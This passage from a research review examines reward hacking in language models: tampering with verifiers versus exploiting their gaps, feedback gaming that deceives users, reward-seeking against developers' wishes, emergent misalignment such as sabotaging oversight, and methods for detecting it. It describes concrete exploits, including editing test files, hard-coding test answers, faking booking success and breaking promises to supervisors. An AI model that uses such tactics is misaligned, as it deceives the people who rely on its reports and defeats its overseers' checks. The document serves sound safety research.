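"Untouched" is also ambiguous in Everitt and colleagues' original grid. The agent that avoids the user and pushes in two rocks earns 2 under the reward function as first built, which suggests a gap, but −2 under the function as the user would have corrected it, which suggests tampering. Everitt and colleagues classify this as tampering, so matching their verdict requires counting the updates that the designers expected as part of the untouched verifier.

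### Where the boundary lies

These cases show that applying the criterion requires deciding what counts as part of the verifier. Extreme definitions of the verifier make the criterion useless. If the verifier includes the folder permissions, even overwriting the tests counts as exploiting a gap, because a second run with the same permissions would let the model overwrite them again. If the verifier is whatever the designers had in mind, every hack counts as tampering, because an ideal verifier would reject every wrong answer.

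A workable boundary encloses what the designers built to compute the reward and expected the model to leave alone. The answer, meaning whatever they asked the model to submit, is outside it. People can still disagree about where the boundary is, but the designers can settle this before training by stating which files, processes and sensors are on each side.

For some exploits, whether the answer failed also depends on what the designers want. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs and found that many of the exploits involved reading the reference solution in a project's stored history of changes. A copied repair may work, so an untouched verifier will reward it. The answer fails only if the designers want to measure whether the model can find the repair itself, rather than just get a working repair. In that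 case, the verifier has a gap because it doesn't check where the repair came from.

These exploits can affect a large part of a benchmark score. Among 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both passed on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed that Fable 5 deliberately used exploits on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. The models may have had different access to the network and to the projects' histories, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

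### Measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues use "measurement tampering" to describe an AI system manipulating several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. They apply the term only when the measurements are robust enough that they are unlikely to all fail together by chance.

One of their examples is a Python program that keeps a diamond in a vault. Three measurements report the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object, and the vault's printed description. In one fake success, the diamond is gone and a rock of equal hardness is in its place. The code has also replaced the methods that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

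Roger and colleagues say that all three measurements have been tampered with. Rescoring with the original methods should show that the shine and description are false, but the hardness reading will stay the same because the rock really is that hard. The hardness check has a gap, since it doesn't require the hard object to be a diamond. Success requires all three measurements to agree, so the overall reward disappears and the case as a whole is tampering.

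Even this verdict depends on treating the replaced methods as part of the verifier, though they belong to the vault, which the code is allowed to alter. If they count as part of the answer, the case resembles the object that equals everything, because the measuring code is intact but relies on information from an altered object about itself.

Roger and colleagues acknowledge that measurement tampering can fit either class, depending on how the developers define the reward. A fake success is tampering if the reward is defined as +1 for a diamond in the vault, but gaming if it is defined as +1 for the appearance of a diamond.

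Another of their datasets contains ordinary programming mistakes. One function should add two numbers but returns twice the first. It passes tests for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 and would pass them again under an untouched verifier, so it counts as a gap under the rescoring criterion. Roger and colleagues describe their datasets as toy versions of measurement tampering, because no AI system with an incentive to tamper produced the examples.

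### Feedback gaming

When people supply the reward, the verifier is partly a person's judgment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

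Everitt and colleagues called manipulating users to get better feedback "feedback tampering". Williams and colleagues prefer "feedback gaming" because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in the user's preferences. They think their models exploit flaws in how users already give feedback. They accept that either description fits the mathematics.

Rescoring gives different results in different settings. A user who started again and read the same false booking message would still approve, because the failed tool call would still be hidden, so this case is gap exploitation. In another setting, the model encourages a user to try something harmful, such as gambling. The user tries it, enjoys it at first, and then rates the model's later messages more highly. Those messages might have received a lower rating if the user had not gambled, so the extra approval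 comes from a change in the evaluator. By this criterion, the second case is tampering, although Williams and colleagues use one term for both.

In a third setting, only 2% of users would approve of encouragement to continue a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Rescoring the encouragement with a random user would usually remove the reward, even though nobody's judgment had changed. The untouched verifier therefore has to be the same person. Researchers can reset a simulated user to an earlier state, but not a real person.

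Kumar and colleagues would not use lasting change as the dividing line. They argue that altering the function that computes feedback is equivalent to altering its output at every step, if the agent observes the same feedback. This holds for the rewards in a given run, but the two differ when someone tries to repair the system. In their blocks example, if the agent moves one block, the system corrects the distance the next time it writes a reward, but if the agent moves the other, which serves as the reference point, every later reward is wrong until someone moves it back.

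### Kind or degree

Researchers also disagree about whether tampering is a form of gaming. Everitt and colleagues keep the two apart except for input tampering, which they count as both. Leike and colleagues treat them as separate branches of reward hacking. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming and ranks it as the most severe.

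Their experiments give the scale some support. The tasks began with flattery, moved on to falsely marking a checklist as complete, and ended with a chance for the model to edit its own reward function. In 10,000 separate attempts at one checklist task, GPT-4o mini never falsified the list. When it could see its reward, reflect and try again, it falsified the list in 2% of sequences, and some stronger models did so in up to 97%.

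McKee-Reid and colleagues then trained GPT-4o mini on successful answers from the earlier tasks. In two of three training runs that used reflection to find these answers, the model later edited its reward function in rare cases, although it had never trained on that task. This suggests that training on milder gaming can lead to tampering, but it doesn't show that the two work in the same way. The researchers also built the progression from milder gaming to tampering into the experiment by arranging the tasks to require increasing skill and deception.

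Much of the disagreement is about what "specification gaming" means. Tampering is a form of it if the term covers every way of earning reward without completing the task, but a separate category if the term covers only exploiting errors in the reward function.

Tampering and gap exploitation differ in kind once the designers have fixed the verifier's boundary. With a deterministic verifier, rescoring an answer either gives the same reward or it doesn't. With a judge that samples its verdicts, the same answer may pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so a tester would have to compare acceptance rates over many attempts. Severity, visibility and persistence can vary by degree within either class. For example, editing one expected value in a test may do less damage than exploiting a gap that lets a model pass every task.

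The distinction matters most when developers choose a repair. In *Multi-step SWE*, the defences against tampering include running the agent's code as a user who can't write to the reward file. This doesn't stop a program from earning credit by always giving the most common answer. In one task, the agent must write software that lays out web pages, and "display: block" is the right value for most page elements, so the verifier credits an element only if all of its layout values are correct. Some exploits need both kinds of repair. For example, running the submission and the test runner in separate processes stops the submission from ending the test runner, and counting the tests catches runs that stopped early for any reason.

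The distinction between tampering and gap exploitation matters much less in GRPO training, because GRPO reinforces editing a test in the same way as giving a wrong answer that passes through a gap in the verifier.

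## Whether exploiting a gap shows an intention to cheat

GRPO reinforces any answer the verifier accepts, so a model can learn to exploit a gap without any notion of a verifier. Helff and colleagues go further, arguing that the models that listed trains were reward hacking rather than failing to understand the task.

### From the shortcut to reward hacking

Their argument has three premises:

1. The models can find rules. GPT-5 mini solved every basic task, so it evidently understood what the prompt asked for.
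2. A list passes a verifier that a developer might plausibly use. Researchers who study the learning of logical rules often judge a rule only by whether it labels the given examples correctly.
3. Training with such a verifier produces lists, as it did in the OLMo experiment.

The best explanation, on this view, is that OpenAI's models list trains because their training rewarded similar shortcuts.

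Success on basic tasks shows that a model understood the request, but not that it could have found the rules it replaced with lists. GPT-5 nano, which produced most of the lists, solved only 3% of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues explain the behavior of small models like this one by a weaker grasp of what the task is for, which sounds like a failure of understanding.

The third premise doesn't establish the conclusion either, because OpenAI's training verifiers are unknown.

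A model might also list trains as a fallback, without aiming at reward. The prompt asks for a rule that implies "eastbound" for all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, and that captures the underlying pattern. A list meets the first condition, so a model that can't find the pattern may simply give a list as the best answer it has. Helff and colleagues partly agree, calling listing by larger models a "deliberate fallback". But reward could still be the cause if a model falls back on lists because they earned reward in training.

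A wrong answer can earn reward without any intention to cheat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined wrong programs that weak tests had rewarded. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search of the wider pool found no known hacking tricks. The untrained models already made most of the same errors. These programs look like honest attempts that happened to pass. A list of train names doesn't look like an honest attempt at a rule, so the paper's findings show only that being rewarded for an error is poor evidence of intent.

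A better test would change what the model believes about the verifier. For example, the model could be led to believe that the verifier renames every train before checking the answer. A model that lists trains to get its answer accepted should then stop, while one that lists them because it has run out of ideas should continue. Helff and colleagues didn't run this test.

### Exploiting a reward and gaming a task

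Some of the disagreement arises because people use "reward hacking" to mean two things. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that the developers didn't intend the reward function to score highly. Nobody can diagnose this from a model's behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward function used in training. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in a prompt, which an observer can recognise without knowing how the model was trained.

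Exploiting a misspecified reward and cheating on a task can each occur without the other. A model trained on users' ratings may learn to flatter users. If the developers didn't want flattery, the model has exploited a misspecified reward, but it hasn't cheated on any task in its prompt. The arithmetic models that learned to open with "Certainly" are a more trivial case, since they still mostly tried to work out the sum.

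*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of task gaming without a misspecified reward. The researchers trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant gamed harmless tasks, and the models then gamed tasks they had not seen. No reward function scored their answers during this training.

In these terms, Helff and colleagues counted task gaming in commercial models and demonstrated misspecified-reward exploitation in OLMo. Their argument depends on such exploitation explaining the gaming in the commercial models. Most published measurements, including Gray Swan's cheating scores and METR's reports on o3, leave the same link unproven, because the evaluators observe finished models and have to infer what training rewarded.

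### Byrnes's complaint about the term

In *steve2152's Shortform*, a thread of short posts still running when OpenAI released o3, Byrnes (2019) objected to calling the model's lying and cheating "reward hacking". Byrnes defines the term as getting a high reinforcement learning reward through strategies that whoever set up the reward didn't want. The examples people were sharing came from ordinary use of o3, where there is no such reward. o3 may have cheated successfully during training, which would count as reward hacking. But OpenAI's training may have been cheat-proof and still pushed the model towards what Byrnes calls "ruthless consequentialism", which then led it to cheat elsewhere.

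Zach Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic had blamed reward hacking in training for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code that handled only particular test cases. Byrnes then became more sympathetic to the claim that o3 cheats because of reward hacking in its training, but still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing the unit tests.

Rauno Arike proposed reserving "reward hacking" for training and using "specification gaming" for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but not its purpose, including an objective stated in a prompt. Byrnes objected that if a customer writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and o3 deletes the tests, o3 is violating the specification, not gaming it. Arike agreed that deleting tests when asked only to debug code is a plain failure to follow instructions, but thought the words "don't cheat" could make some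 cases harder to classify.

Another commenter, Kei, defended the broader usage. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "reward hacking" for undesired behaviour that scores well on an evaluation, whether or not the evaluation was used in training, and Kei thought it useful to have a term for that behaviour. Byrnes replied that the term suggests a hypothesis about the cause, namely that the model would not cheat if cheating had never been rewarded in training. The hypothesis may be true, but Byrnes wants people to state it openly.

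This question matters in practice because the remedy depends on why models game tasks. Closing gaps in verifiers should help if those gaps are the cause, but it may not if training made the models persist by any means.

### Does reasoning training increase gaming?

The best evidence on the cause comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. Three of the eight involve coding or a command line.

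In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete several tasks, each described in a separate file, but one file is empty. According to the prompt, a program will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, saw that it looked only at the format, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In the customer-service setting, the model should end every conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measure gaming by how much more often the model withholds the link from angry customers than from friendly ones.

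These settings differ in how much they reveal about a model's aims. A model might invent a summary to fill a blank. Withholding the link only from customers likely to give a bad rating is harder to explain unless the model's behaviour depends on the rating it expects.

The researchers compared four pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate reasoning from other models. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This difference would be expected if models carry over habits from training, since their training included many coding problems.

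Part of the increase may come from greater ability. Some of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings, including data entry, so they had no chance to game them. OLMo's later version had also trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only change. On the question Byrnes raised, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming in the frontier models they tested comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that training imparts. The study makes it likely that reasoning training increases task gaming, but it doesn't show that misspecified rewards are the reason.

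The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned. More reasoning should increase gaming if it is deliberate and reduce it if it is a hasty reaction. All six models in this test gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort, so gaming doesn't always need deliberation.

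Giving models an honest alternative reduced gaming in some cases, which supports the idea that models often game as a fallback. When the data-entry prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. An option to give up worked less well on programming problems that contained a wrong test. If models invented answers mainly because they had no acceptable way to leave an answer out, a better prompt would help even if the verifier stayed the same.

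### Whether models aim at reward

Even if faulty rewards caused the gaming, reward need not be the models' goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is a signal that changes a model during training, but doesn't automatically make the model value reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Turner's essay for the related point that a model can consistently earn high reward without any internal concept of reward.

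On this view, most recent reward hacking is weak evidence about a model's aims. A model may write the expected test results into its code because it interprets the task as making the tests pass, but a model that wanted reward for its own sake would write the same code. Tampering is no clearer evidence, because rewriting test.py also makes the tests pass.

Defenders of the opposite view cite what models write while they reason. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that earlier systems usually found hacks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then misbehave on purpose to score well. OpenAI has published reasoning from a test in which a model considered what answer would "maximize final reward". Unlike the game-playing agents of earlier research, language models learn from text what rewards and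 graders are before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore think about reward early in training, and training can reinforce those thoughts.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it intended to cheat. The model may mention reward because it treats a high score as a sign that it has done the task properly, and it may act on beliefs about a grader that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

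### When the grader and the developer disagree

Suppose a model learns that its grader favours list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and then starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like list comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues separate these possibilities by setting the grader's preferences against those of others, such as users or OpenAI's leadership.

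They train two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy reads that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy reads the reverse. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on it. The researchers then give both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculate

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

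A positive gap means the model favors the grader over users, and a negative gap means the reverse. When averaging across tasks and coding styles, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The balance between parties other than the grader changed much less.

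A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a tool to finish a coding task, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and then broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
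| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint followed the grader in both directions, even when that made it more honest than the leadership in the documents wanted. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model valued its promises. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a test involving falsifying regulatory reports.

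Højmark and colleagues distinguish this general tendency, which they call reward-seeking, from a narrow hacking habit such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped. To see whether the two occur together, they tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hacking training seems to have taught gpt-oss-120b something more general than editing test files.

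The changes are more reliable than the absolute levels. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please a particular party, then tried to identify that party with the method. This mostly worked, but the version trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model's lean towards the grader. The o3 results also come from one training run, and the rise was weaker and less consistent on two of the four main coding evaluations.

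The method doesn't determine a model's ultimate goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. But their results show that some models trained by reinforcement learning act on beliefs about what a grader rewards, against their developers' wishes. An intention to satisfy the verifier is therefore a serious possibility in other shortcuts, including the lists of trains, but each case needs its own test.

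### What each kind teaches a model

Redwood's models learned by editing test files, which is tampering. Training that rewards gap exploitation might have milder effects on a model's character, which would matter to developers. Two studies from 2025 offer an indirect comparison.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on Anthropic's coding environments, where most of the exploits attacked the test harness. One used the same kind of pytest configuration file that spread between models in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The models learned about the exploits beforehand, either from their prompts or from invented documents. Those that learned to hack then misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging oversight or pretending to be aligned.

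In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models and programming-contest problems. When the prompt described three exploits and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most training settings. The effect on other behaviour was inconsistent. The runs with the worst misbehaviour scored between 4.0% and 6.4% on an overall measure of misalignment.

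When the models instead learned about the exploits from documents, one run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had a misalignment score of 12.8%. That score matches a simple average of six tests, and most of it came from one of them, Frame Colleague, in which the model misbehaved 65% of the time. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack in this setting. For two of the four models, reading the documents raised the misalignment score before reinforcement learning began, so the hacking can't explain all of the misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such increase from the documents alone.

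*School of Reward Hacks* trained models to imitate exploits that don't alter the scorer. In its examples, an assistant satisfies the stated measure of success on a harmless task but misses the point of the task. Many of the tasks don't involve computers. After training, the models gamed new tasks, including some where gaming was more serious, and some of the models, but not all, became misaligned in other ways. Tampering therefore doesn't seem necessary for wider misalignment.

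The two studies can't show which kind of exploit does more harm, because their training methods, models and tasks also differed. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model repeats what worked for it, whereas Taylor and colleagues had models imitate finished examples. Any of these differences could have changed the amount of misalignment, and two of them could have cancelled out, making the results look similar.

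Both studies also used behaviour that a reader would recognise as cheating, which may matter more than whether the behaviour changes the verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* makes this point about its own wrong programs, which had no "cheating semantics" that could teach a model to see itself as a cheat. Results from inoculation prompting also suggest that the meaning of the act matters. In this technique, developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so using it no longer defies them, but the exploit and its reward stay the same. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the wider misalignment, although models can still generalise badly.

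If that explanation is right, a model might learn more about cheating from a bare list of trains than from a subtle bug that passes weak tests, although both exploit a gap. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, with rewards of equal size and the same rule against cheating. One copy could earn reward by editing the tests, another by openly gaming an intact test, and a third through errors that look like honest mistakes. Measuring each copy's gap between grader and developer before and after training would show whether it had learned to follow the grader or had learned only a particular way to pass.

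## Detecting the exploitation of a verifier gap

To prevent gap exploitation or study what it teaches a model, developers need to know which accepted answers are wrong. They can't find these answers by comparing files or rescoring, because no file has changed and every answer gets the same reward again. Moya and colleagues prove that even with a complete log of training, developers aren't guaranteed to find the wrong answers that were accepted.

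### Why the training record isn't enough

Suppose a model must write a program that returns the largest number in a list, and no test uses an empty list. Given an empty list, program A returns 0 and program B stops with an error message. Both pass every test, but which one is wrong depends on whether the designers want 0 or an error message in that case.

Two training runs can start from the same model and use the same random choices, with A wrong in one run and B wrong in the other. At the first step, both runs sample the same answer, the verifier gives it the same reward, and the model receives the same update. Every later step therefore also starts from the same model in both runs. The two runs leave identical records, even if each record includes every prompt, answer, reward, parameter and gradient.

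Proposition 4.1 is about detecting whether any accepted errors exist. A run in which the designers would be happy with either program produces the same record as one in which B is wrong, so an alarm that relies on the record goes off equally often in both cases. If it goes off in 90% of runs with accepted errors, it also goes off in 90% of runs without them.

Knowing that one of the programs is wrong doesn't reveal which one. A monitor that labels B as the error is right in one run and wrong in the other. Its probabilities of a mistake in the two runs add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more (Proposition 4.2).

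Proposition 4.3 extends the argument to repairs, which are adjustments to the updates meant to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. An adjustment based on the record is the same in both runs, so if it makes B rarer, it reduces errors in one run and correct answers in the other.

This limit also applies to regularisation, a common safeguard that penalises certain changes to the model, such as moving too far from its starting point. In an example from Moya and colleagues, training has already made the correct answer more likely than at the start, so the penalty pulls the model back and makes the error more common again. They also simulated a penalty on steep reward gradients. Without it, training made one group of accepted answers more common and another less common throughout. A strong penalty reversed this at less than a quarter of the recorded times. Whether the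 reversal was an improvement depends on which group was correct, and the penalty contains no information about that.

The proofs hold the verifier, the prompts, the starting model and the training method fixed. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, though no guarantee is possible without this assumption either. They also assume that the record contains no information about correctness except the verifier's rewards. The strictest condition is that a method must work for every division of the accepted answers into right and wrong. The propositions allow some monitors to succeed on some tasks. Someone who reads programs A and B and knows what the designers want can tell which is wrong, but that knowledge comes from outside the verifier. Every detection method needs some outside knowledge of this kind, and it fails where that knowledge is false or incomplete.

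### Changing what should not matter

In an invariance test, the tester changes a feature of the task that is known to have no bearing on the right answer, then checks again. Helff and colleagues did this when they renamed the trains. For the program that finds the largest number, a tester could shuffle each test list, which doesn't change the right result, so nobody has to work out a new one. A program that compares the numbers will still pass, but one that recognises the original lists and returns stored results will fail.

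When a model's answer is only a number, a tester can't rerun it on a changed task as they could a program or a logical rule, so they have to change the question and ask the model again. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, presented as the problem's ID number. They then replaced the ID with a wrong one, which shouldn't affect a model that solves the problem. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had learned to copy the ID and failed when the researchers removed or replaced the ID. This kind of test examines the model's behaviour rather than one particular answer. Because the model samples a new answer each time, a single failure could be due to chance.

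An invariance test catches only answers that depend on the feature the tester changed. Shuffling the lists doesn't reveal how a program handles an empty one, and renaming the trains doesn't expose a list of descriptions. The change must also leave the right answer unchanged. If the task were to return the first number above 10, shuffling the list would make correct programs fail the test. Wang and colleagues knew which feature to change because they had planted the loophole, but in ordinary training a developer has to guess.

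### Checking the same answers more strictly

Developers can also score the accepted answers with a second, stricter verifier that plays no part in training. For code, this usually means hidden tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones were wrong. With two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%. Since a correct program can fail the extra tests, a failure is only a reason to inspect the program.

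For 313 of 378 tasks, the extra tests included none of the original ones, so a program could pass all the extra tests and fail an original one. A developer who wants the second check to be at least as strict as the first has to run both sets.

When answers have no tests, a judge model can provide a second score. Yoon and colleagues used judges to score answers that a program had checked only for a constraint, such as a word limit. The most informative prompts are those on which the original model failed the constraint check and the trained model passed. On these prompts, training with the constraint check alone lowered the judged quality by 2.05 points out of 10, compared with an average of 1.55 points over the whole benchmark.

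Yoon and colleagues also compared current commercial models without training anything. They gave each model the same requests with and without a constraint. Every model answered the plain requests well, and those with the highest constraint scores tended to lose the most quality when a constraint was added. Since the models could answer the plain requests well, a general lack of ability doesn't explain their bad answers to the constrained versions. The constraint could still be hard to combine with a good answer.

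A stricter check can share a gap with the verifier it is meant to test. For example, programs with hard-coded test answers passed both of Hu and colleagues' evaluators. A model is also a poor judge of its own errors. In an exploratory part of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, two leading models reviewed their own wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and were only weakly able to recognise that the programs were wrong. A hidden test is most useful while it stays out of the reward. Once developers train on it, the model can learn to exploit any gaps in the test, and the developers need another independent check.

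### Auditing a sample

The most direct way to detect exploitation is to have a person examine some of the accepted answers and label each one right or wrong. Moya and colleagues call each label an audit. In the example of programs A and B, one audit of B settles the question that the whole training record left open.

A random sample of accepted answers also shows how common errors are among them. If a fraction q of accepted answers are wrong, the chance of finding no error in n audits is (1 − q)ⁿ. A developer needs 59 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 5% of accepted answers are wrong, and 299 if 1% are.

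Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct training. Simply pushing the model away from the errors that the audits find can make correct answers rarer too, or make the model produce more answers that the verifier rejects, because correct answers and errors depend on the same parameters. Their method, projected audit correction, removes the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate.

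Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest. The method adds this correction to the usual update g:

u = −λ(h − ((g · h) / ‖g‖²)g)

where λ sets the strength. The term subtracted from h is the part that points along g, so what remains is at right angles to g and has no immediate effect on acceptance. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong. If acceptance rises at the same rate as before and the errors become rarer, correct answers must become more common.

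In the earlier example, the correct answer had a probability of 0.10, the accepted error 0.60 and the rejected answer 0.30. The table gives each probability's rate of change, using λ = 10 for both corrections.

| Correction | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.002 | +0.079 | −0.077 |
| Push away from the error | +0.142 | −0.857 | +0.715 |
| The same push, projected | +0.124 | −0.046 | −0.077 |

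With the projection, the rejected answer declines exactly as it did before, and the correct answer gains probability from both the rejected answer and the error. Otherwise, most of the probability that the error loses goes to the rejected answer. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward, which here requires λ to be above about 6.3. Theorem 5.1 guarantees this result at a given moment if the correction is that strong and the audits cover every accepted error the model might produce. Partial coverage can still work if the audited errors resemble the rest.

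Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task in which copying a wrong hint always earned the reward. The program that generated the task supplied the audit labels. The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct (%) | Accepted errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
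| GRPO alone | – | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter | 95.2 | 4.4 |

Auditing reversed the outcome, and auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. With projection, auditing a quarter took an average of only 72 labels per run. Projection made less difference, though it helped the model improve sooner. When every accepted answer was audited, 85.0% of answers were correct after five rounds with projection, compared with 65.6% without it. By the end, the simpler correction without projection was slightly ahead, but the differences were about as large as the variation between runs.

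These conditions favoured auditing. More than half of the starting model's accepted answers were wrong, so even a small sample contained many errors. If only one accepted answer in a thousand were wrong, auditing 72 at random would find no errors 93% of the time. The labels were also perfect, whereas people make mistakes, and the theorem doesn't cover auditors who consistently mislabel the same kind of answer. Random audits are probably much better at finding a trick that works on many prompts than an error that works on only one, because each use of the trick is another chance to notice it.

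### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Labels take effort to collect, so Wang and colleagues developed a test for hacking, called TRACE, that doesn't need them. TRACE assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem, so it measures how much of its written reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward. The total length of the reasoning doesn't show this, since a model can write several paragraphs after it already has an answer.

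To compute a TRACE score, the tester cuts off the model's finished reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately from each one. For mathematics, the model gives five answers at each point, and the verifier scores them. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the percentage of the reasoning kept.

Suppose the cuts are at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. A model that solves the problem might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, while a model that copies a leaked answer might earn 1 every time. The average of the five values, which approximates the area, is 0.36 for the first model and 1 for the second. TRACE flags an answer if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

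Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of loophole in mathematics and programming tasks. One put the answer in the prompt, as with the ID numbers. The other was a faulty verifier that accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing the word "else". In one mathematics example, a model worked through how many ways seven books could be arranged on a shelf, reached 115,200, and submitted −115,200. Its reasoning showed no sign of the trick, but the model also gave negative answers when the researchers cut the reasoning short.

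One experiment compared TRACE with a monitor, a language model that read the full reasoning. Both were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. When a model had learned to use answers in the prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. The monitors were open models from 2024 with 72 billion and 32 billion parameters, so a current model might do considerably better.

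TRACE can also help find unknown loopholes. In one experiment, only about a quarter of the training problems contained the answer as an ID. Once the model had learned to exploit this loophole, the TRACE scores separated into two groups. The researchers sorted the model's answers by score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the ID numbers. Sorting the answers by the reader's verdicts did not reveal the loophole.

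Proposition 4.1 rules out detection using only the model and the verifier. TRACE takes only these as inputs, but it adds outside information by assuming that cheating takes less reasoning than solving the problem. If that assumption is false, the method has no guarantee. A model can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question early without any loophole, and an honest model that habitually keeps reasoning after it has found the answer will also get a high score. If the starting model already cheats, the threshold is too high and the test misses cases. TRACE also doesn't apply to a model that writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model in one programming experiment.

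TRACE would probably also miss wrong programs that look like honest attempts and happen to pass weak tests, because the model may have used the usual amount of reasoning to write them. The method works only if testers can cut the model's reasoning short and have the model continue from that point, which the developers of many commercial models don't allow.

### Testing the verifier before training

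Fuzzing a verifier can reveal gaps before any model has learned to exploit them. The method in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (June 2026) starts from tasks with known answers and generates several types of wrong responses, such as ones that mention the right number but give a different final answer. It then runs each response through the verifier and a stricter one. Any response that only the first verifier accepts indicates a possible gap.

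The study tested fuzzing on verifiers with deliberate bugs. These verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to another program) and 56% of the wrong code. The stricter verifiers accepted none. Because the bugs were planted, these results show that fuzzing can find such bugs, but not how common they are. Fuzzing also helps to choose a repair. The first verifier accepted 100 of 120 wrong mathematics answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest.

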